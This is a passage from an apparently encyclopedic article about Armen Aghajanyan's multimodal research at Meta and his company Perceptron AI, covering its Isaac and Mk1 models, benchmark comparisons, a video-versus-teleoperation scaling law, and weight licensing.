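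Adding mixture-of-depths to MoMa gave the lowest training loss but worsened perplexity on the same web pages to 41.4. The team traced this to the auxiliary routers. In a smaller model, random errors in just over 0.5% of the routing choices were enough to cancel the benefit, and the team considered a lower error rate impractical. A token that wrongly skips a layer misses that layer's processing altogether, whereas one sent to the wrong expert can still get useful processing from another.

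Lin and colleagues did not score any generated captions or images, because the test models had too little training to produce meaningful ones. Their results measure only how well the models predict data, so they do not show whether a full-size MoMa would have generated or described images better than Chameleon.

### Later evidence on early fusion

MoMa started from early fusion. The most direct test of that choice is *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, for which a mostly Apple team trained 457 models in 2025. When the team trained early-fusion and late-fusion models from scratch, loss fell at almost the same rate with compute $C$, roughly as $C^{-0.049}$, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11% with either design. For a given compute budget, the best early-fusion model trained on more data and had fewer parameters, so it takes less compute to run. Early-fusion models also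 trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning, 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 47.6% with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion on five sets of questions about images.

This supports only part of Chameleon's design. The Apple team's early-fusion models took in image patches directly, without an image tokenizer, and produced only text. The study is evidence for reading text and images in one network, but it did not test whether the same network should also generate images. The October 2026 scaling laws paper that Zettlemoyer co-wrote gives some reason to doubt that it should, since image generation accounted for much of the damage to vision.

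The comparison was also unfavorable to late fusion, which appeals to developers mainly because they can reuse networks that are already trained. In a separate experiment, the Apple team compared an early-fusion model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but on text and mixed documents it might need as many as a trillion. The team concluded that training from scratch could be more efficient if the language model's own training is counted. But a developer who can download that language model for free has good reason to think that starting from it is more efficient.

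Detailed images are also difficult for early-fusion models because they greatly increase the number of image tokens to process. Late-fusion models commonly shorten the encoder's output first, and the Apple team thought early fusion might need other methods. Aghajanyan's company, Perceptron, later took the less expensive approach of building on existing models. It lists the language model Qwen3-1.7B and Google's image encoder SigLIP2 as the base models for *Isaac-0.1-Base*.

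In the same study, eight experts with learned routing clearly beat a fixed split between one image expert and one text expert. That split matches only the simplest version of MoMa, which had also lost to eight shared experts on text. The Apple team did not test MoMa's full design, with learned routing inside each group, so the result is not direct evidence against it. The team also found that shared experts came to specialise in text or images without a rule requiring it, most strongly in the first and last layers and less in the middle. MoMa imposed its split in every layer, which may be more separation than the middle layers need.

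### Leaving Meta

Aghajanyan left Meta within months of the MoMa paper. According to VentureBeat, Perceptron.ai Inc. filed a registration in Washington State on 9 October 2024 as a company formed elsewhere, listing Shrivastava and Aghajanyan as governors. Perceptron dates its founding to November 2024. The dates need not conflict, because a company can register before it opens for business, but they do not establish exactly when either founder left Meta.

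Aghajanyan announced his departure in the late-2024 post that VentureBeat quotes, saying that he and Shrivastava had teamed up to develop AI for the physical world. This is the only reason the outlet reports from him, and it includes no complaint about Meta. Shrivastava said the company grew out of his own work on efficiency, multimodality and new model architectures. VentureBeat thought the founding appeared to follow directly from the pair's research at Meta. The order of the papers fits that inference, but the outlet doesn't quote Aghajanyan giving it as a reason.

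## Perceptron AI, November 2024 to December 2026

Aghajanyan is Perceptron's chief executive and Shrivastava is its chief technology officer. The Bellevue company aims to build what it calls physical AI, meaning systems that perceive, reason about and act in the physical world. In the May 2026 announcement of its main commercial model, Aghajanyan said the founders wanted "to make the physical world legible to AI systems".

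So far, Perceptron's work has involved cameras more often than robots. The company says it is a small team that works entirely in person, with customers in manufacturing, logistics and security. According to VentureBeat, early users are using its software to clip highlights from live sports, check assembly steps on production lines and sort recordings of human-operated robots into training data. Shrivastava called robotics "the hardest test" of physical AI because a robot has to perceive, reason and act in one continuous loop. He expects the other problems to become tractable once robotics is solved.

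Bessemer Venture Partners lists Perceptron among its robotics and physical AI investments but does not say how much it invested. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported in October that Physical Intelligence, a competing robotics company, was looking to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion.

### Isaac 0.1 and 0.2

Perceptron released its first model, Isaac 0.1, in September 2025. It has 2 billion parameters and answers questions about pictures, marking the parts each answer refers to. A user can ask what is broken in a machine, for example, and get an answer with the damaged area highlighted. Perceptron says this reduces made-up answers and makes the model's reasoning easier to check. Instead of training a separate detector for a defect, a user can also include a few labelled examples of it in the prompt.

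Unlike Chameleon, Isaac 0.1 is a late-fusion model. Perceptron built it from Alibaba's language model Qwen3-1.7B and a version of the image encoder SigLIP2 with about 400 million parameters. These two components contain nearly all of the model's 2 billion parameters.

Isaac 0.1 also processes images differently from Chameleon. Chameleon's tokenizer rounded image data to a fixed set of codes, while Isaac 0.1's encoder, SigLIP2, passes on the unrounded numbers. That probably helps the model read small print and gauges, which matters to industrial customers. The tradeoff is that Isaac 0.1 cannot generate images, but people inspecting machines rarely need it to.

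Aghajanyan later set a standard that Isaac 0.1 does not meet. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Researching the frontier of robotics* (2026) recounts a March 2026 panel in San Francisco, where he said that companies building foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) "more or less have to own the full stack". He thought it too risky for separate teams to run different stages of training without a shared plan. He also warned against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs: "You're never going to be able to get past whatever you distilled from."

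Because Perceptron started from Alibaba's parameters, Alibaba chose the data and methods for most of the language training behind Isaac 0.1. Reusing parameters this way is not distillation, and further training can improve a model well beyond its starting point.

Isaac 0.2 followed in December 2025, in versions with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. It can write out short reasoning steps before it answers. Perceptron also added a feature called Focus, which lets the model crop and enlarge part of a picture. This may make it possible to read a dial that takes up only a few dozen pixels in a wide shot of a factory. Voxel51, which makes software for managing image data, lists a limit of 60 megapixels for pictures and a context window (the amount of material the model can process at once) of 16,384 tokens.

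Perceptron made Isaac 0.2 small so that it could begin answering within 200 milliseconds on devices such as robots and cameras, where sending video to a data centre would take too long. The company says Isaac 0.2 outperforms models ten times its size on visual reasoning and perception tasks.

### Mk1

On 12 May 2026 Perceptron launched Mk1, short for "Mark One", a closed model that customers access through the company's servers. VentureBeat reports that the company spent 16 months developing its training recipe. Mk1 answers questions about video and can give the times when an event happens. It can also point to objects, count hundreds of them in a crowded scene and read analogue gauges.

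Mk1 costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. Perceptron's comparison chart combines these into a single price of $0.30, which corresponds to eight input tokens for every output token. That ratio is reasonable for video, where a long recording may lead to a one-line answer. On the chart, OpenAI's GPT-5 costs nearly $2.00 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about $3.00, so Mk1 is roughly 85% to 90% cheaper.

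Mk1 processes video at up to 2 frames a second and has a context window of 32,000 tokens. If each frame took 100 tokens, a hypothetical figure, the window would fill in 160 seconds at the maximum frame rate. Longer recordings would need fewer frames per second or several requests. The frame rate also limits how precisely Mk1 can time an event. As an example of Mk1's physical reasoning, VentureBeat describes it judging whether a basketball player shot before the buzzer, based on the ball's position and the shot clock. The ball can leave the player's hand and travel some distance in the half second between frames, so Mk1 may be unable to judge a close call.

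The scores below come from Perceptron's own comparisons.

| Benchmark | Task | Mk1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatialBench | Judging where objects are in relation to each other | 85.1 | Qwen3.5-27B about 84.5, Google's Robotics-ER 1.5 78.4 |
| RefSpatialBench | Pointing to a place described in words | 72.4 | GPT-5m 9.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.2 |
| EgoSchema, hard subset | Answering questions about first-person video | 41.4 | Qwen3.5-27B 41.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 25.0 |

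Mk1's lead is largest in pointing. The general-purpose models scored as low as 2.2, perhaps because they had little training in giving exact coordinates rather than because they misunderstood the scenes. Either way, a robot needs those coordinates to grasp something. Mk1 was barely ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on one test, however, and level with it on another. EgoSchema offers five answers per question, so guessing would score about 20, and a score of 41.4 is still far from reliable.

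These comparisons are also out of date. Perceptron's tests included OpenAI's GPT-5 models, but the cloud company DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists OpenAI models up to GPT-6.2.

### Isaac 0.5

In August 2026, Perceptron moved from interpreting video to controlling robots with Isaac 0.5. The model has 36 billion parameters, 18 times as many as Isaac 0.1. Perceptron trained it on three trillion tokens, including a million hours of general video and 100,000 hours of robot experience from more than 35 kinds of robot. One network answers questions about video, points to objects, estimates how far a task has progressed and produces a robot's movements.

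To control a robot, the model reads recent camera images, an instruction, the robot's current state and the commands it has already issued. These form one sequence, much as text and images did in Chameleon. The model can then produce movements in two ways. It can predict tokens from a separate vocabulary of 2,048 action codes, which stand for movements as Chameleon's image tokens stood for squares of a picture. Alternatively, an additional network can use the main network's internal state to generate a chunk, a short series of continuous movements, by gradually refining random noise. Isaac 0.5 works out the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause.

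Like MoMa, Isaac 0.5 is a mixture of experts, but it does not separate its experts by modality. Any token can use up to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, or none. A token that uses none still goes through an expert that all tokens share. This shared expert may avoid the damage that wrongly skipped layers did in MoMa's mixture-of-depths version.

Perceptron describes Isaac 0.5's main network as "Qwen-family", which could mean that it started from Alibaba's trained parameters or only that it follows Qwen's design. If Perceptron reused the parameters, it doesn't own the full stack behind Isaac 0.5 either.

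### Learning from video without robot commands

Most video contains no robot commands, so it cannot directly teach a model which movement to make. Perceptron's solution was to have Isaac 0.5 predict what would happen next in a video, but not what the next picture would look like. The model predicts a "percept", a compact description of changes that matter to a task, such as which object moved or whether a grasp held. The training objective is

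$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{percept}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(g_\theta(o_{\le t}),\, z_{t+\Delta}\right)\right]$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ is everything the model has observed up to time $t$, and $g_\theta$ is the network making the prediction. The correct percept at a later time is $z_{t+\Delta}$, which Perceptron derives from later frames of the same video. The function $\ell$ measures the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training examples.

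Suppose a video shows a hand reaching for a cup. A model that predicts pixels has to get every visual detail right, including the folds of the sleeve and the light on the table. Isaac 0.5 only needs to predict that the hand will touch the cup and lift it. The drawback is that someone has to decide what belongs in a percept, and this objective teaches the model nothing about what they leave out.

Aghajanyan had argued for this approach on the March panel, five months before the release. He said that "pixel-level reconstruction is not the best way to do world modeling", which means predicting how the surroundings will change. He expected a "semantic formulation", based on meaning instead of appearance, to make training much easier. Bessemer Venture Partners reports that he thought the idea was getting too little investment. His work at Meta had taken a different approach, with CM3 and CM3Leon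 learning to reproduce whole pictures token by token. Perceptron's model card for Isaac 0.5 does not compare percepts with pixel prediction, so it is unclear how much percepts contribute to the model's performance.

### A scaling law for video and robot data

The most useful data for controlling a robot usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person operates the robot while software records its camera footage and movements. This data is expensive because each hour of it takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. Perceptron wanted to know how much of this data cheaper video could replace.

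The team trained Isaac on many mixtures of four kinds of data: general video, first-person video, teleoperation, and UMI data, which people record with a hand-held gripper instead of a robot. They then measured each model's action loss, its error in predicting a robot's movements, on recordings not used in training.

If $L(V, T)$ is the action loss after training on $V$ hours of general video and $T$ hours of teleoperation, Perceptron found that

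$$L(1{,}000,\; 5{,}900) \approx L(1{,}000{,}000,\; 28) \approx 2.50$$

The model needed about 5,900 hours of teleoperation to reach a loss of 2.50 with a thousand hours of video, and about 28 hours with a million. The thousandfold increase in video cut the teleoperation requirement by a factor of roughly 210.

The model card plots the whole curve but gives only these two points as numbers. If the curve between them is a straight line on log-log axes, then $T$ is proportional to $V^{-0.77}$, and each tenfold increase in video cuts the teleoperation requirement about sixfold. The two middle rows below depend on that assumption.

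| General video (hours) | Teleoperation needed (hours) | Extra video for each teleoperation hour saved since the row above (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,900 | |
| 10,000 | about 990 | about 2 |
| 100,000 | about 170 | about 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | about 6,500 |

The first tenfold increase in video is well worthwhile, since two hours of video replace an hour of teleoperation. The last tenfold increase adds 900,000 hours of video to save about 140 hours of teleoperation, which is hard to justify for a single robot. It makes more sense for a model that many people will adapt to different robots, because Perceptron pays for the video once and everyone who downloads the model benefits.

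The figure of 28 hours of teleoperation applies to one level of loss and does not show that 28 hours are enough to teach a robot a job. Perceptron used 100,000 hours of robot experience for the finished model, which suggests that it wanted to do considerably better. Even with a low action loss, a robot may fail to complete its task, since small errors can add up as it moves. The model in these experiments also learned from all the data together, whereas someone adapting the finished model to a new robot would add teleoperation data afterwards and might need more or less of it.

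The model card does not describe a test like the one for the 2023 scaling law, whose prediction was checked against a larger training run.

Dyna Robotics (2026), whose co-founder Jason Ma had been on the March panel with Aghajanyan, also used video. On 10 August 2026 it announced what it called the "first true scaling law in robotics", after training its model on more than a million hours of first-person video. Two companies reporting gains from video in the same month makes the general idea more credible, though both were promoting their own products.

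Aghajanyan's comments on the panel also suggest that he does not see video as a complete substitute for robot data. "Different qualities of data have their own respective stages where they're useful," he said. He estimated that 50,000 to 60,000 hours of teleoperation data were openly available and thought this data suited the middle of training, but he probably would not use it for the final fine-tuning that gets a particular robot working.

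### Open and closed models

Perceptron has released the weights of all three Isaac models, but on different terms.

| Model | Release | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac 0.1 | September 2025 | CC BY-NC 4.0: free for non-commercial use |
| Isaac 0.2 | December 2025 | CC BY-NC 4.0: free for non-commercial use |
| Mk1 | May 2026 | Closed: customers pay to use it through Perceptron's servers |
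| Isaac 0.5 | August 2026 | Apache 2.0: free for any use, including commercial |

Perceptron called Isaac 0.1 "open-source", although its licence ruled out commercial use. "Open weights" is more accurate, as it was for Chameleon. Isaac 0.2's code was under Apache 2.0, but its weights were under the non-commercial licence. Hugging Face, which hosts Isaac 0.5's weights, lists them under Apache 2.0, so a manufacturer can build the model into a robot and sell it without paying Perceptron.

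The company also published the code for training and running Isaac 0.5, along with evaluation tools. Outsiders can adapt the model but probably cannot repeat its training from scratch, because the model card does not list the training recordings among the downloads.

The mix of open and closed models makes commercial sense. Companies can buy a licence to run the earlier Isaac models commercially on their own machines. Perceptron also sells access to Mk1 and the Isaac models through a single service, along with tools for detecting objects and searching images and video. Isaac 0.5 is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies don't need to buy one, but the model card gives a sales address for those that want help installing it.

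The card also includes the company's clearest statement on openness: "Open models are essential to robotics progress." It is unsigned, so the words may not be Aghajanyan's. His panel remarks were about open data, not open weights, and do not explain why Perceptron kept Mk1 closed but released Isaac 0.5 freely.

On the panel and in the Mk1 announcement, Aghajanyan also gave no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The closest he came was to say of robotics, "We're really, really early on all the fundamental research". Bessemer, an investor in his company, was more optimistic in its introduction to the same discussion, predicting that robotics would have its ChatGPT moment sooner than most people think.
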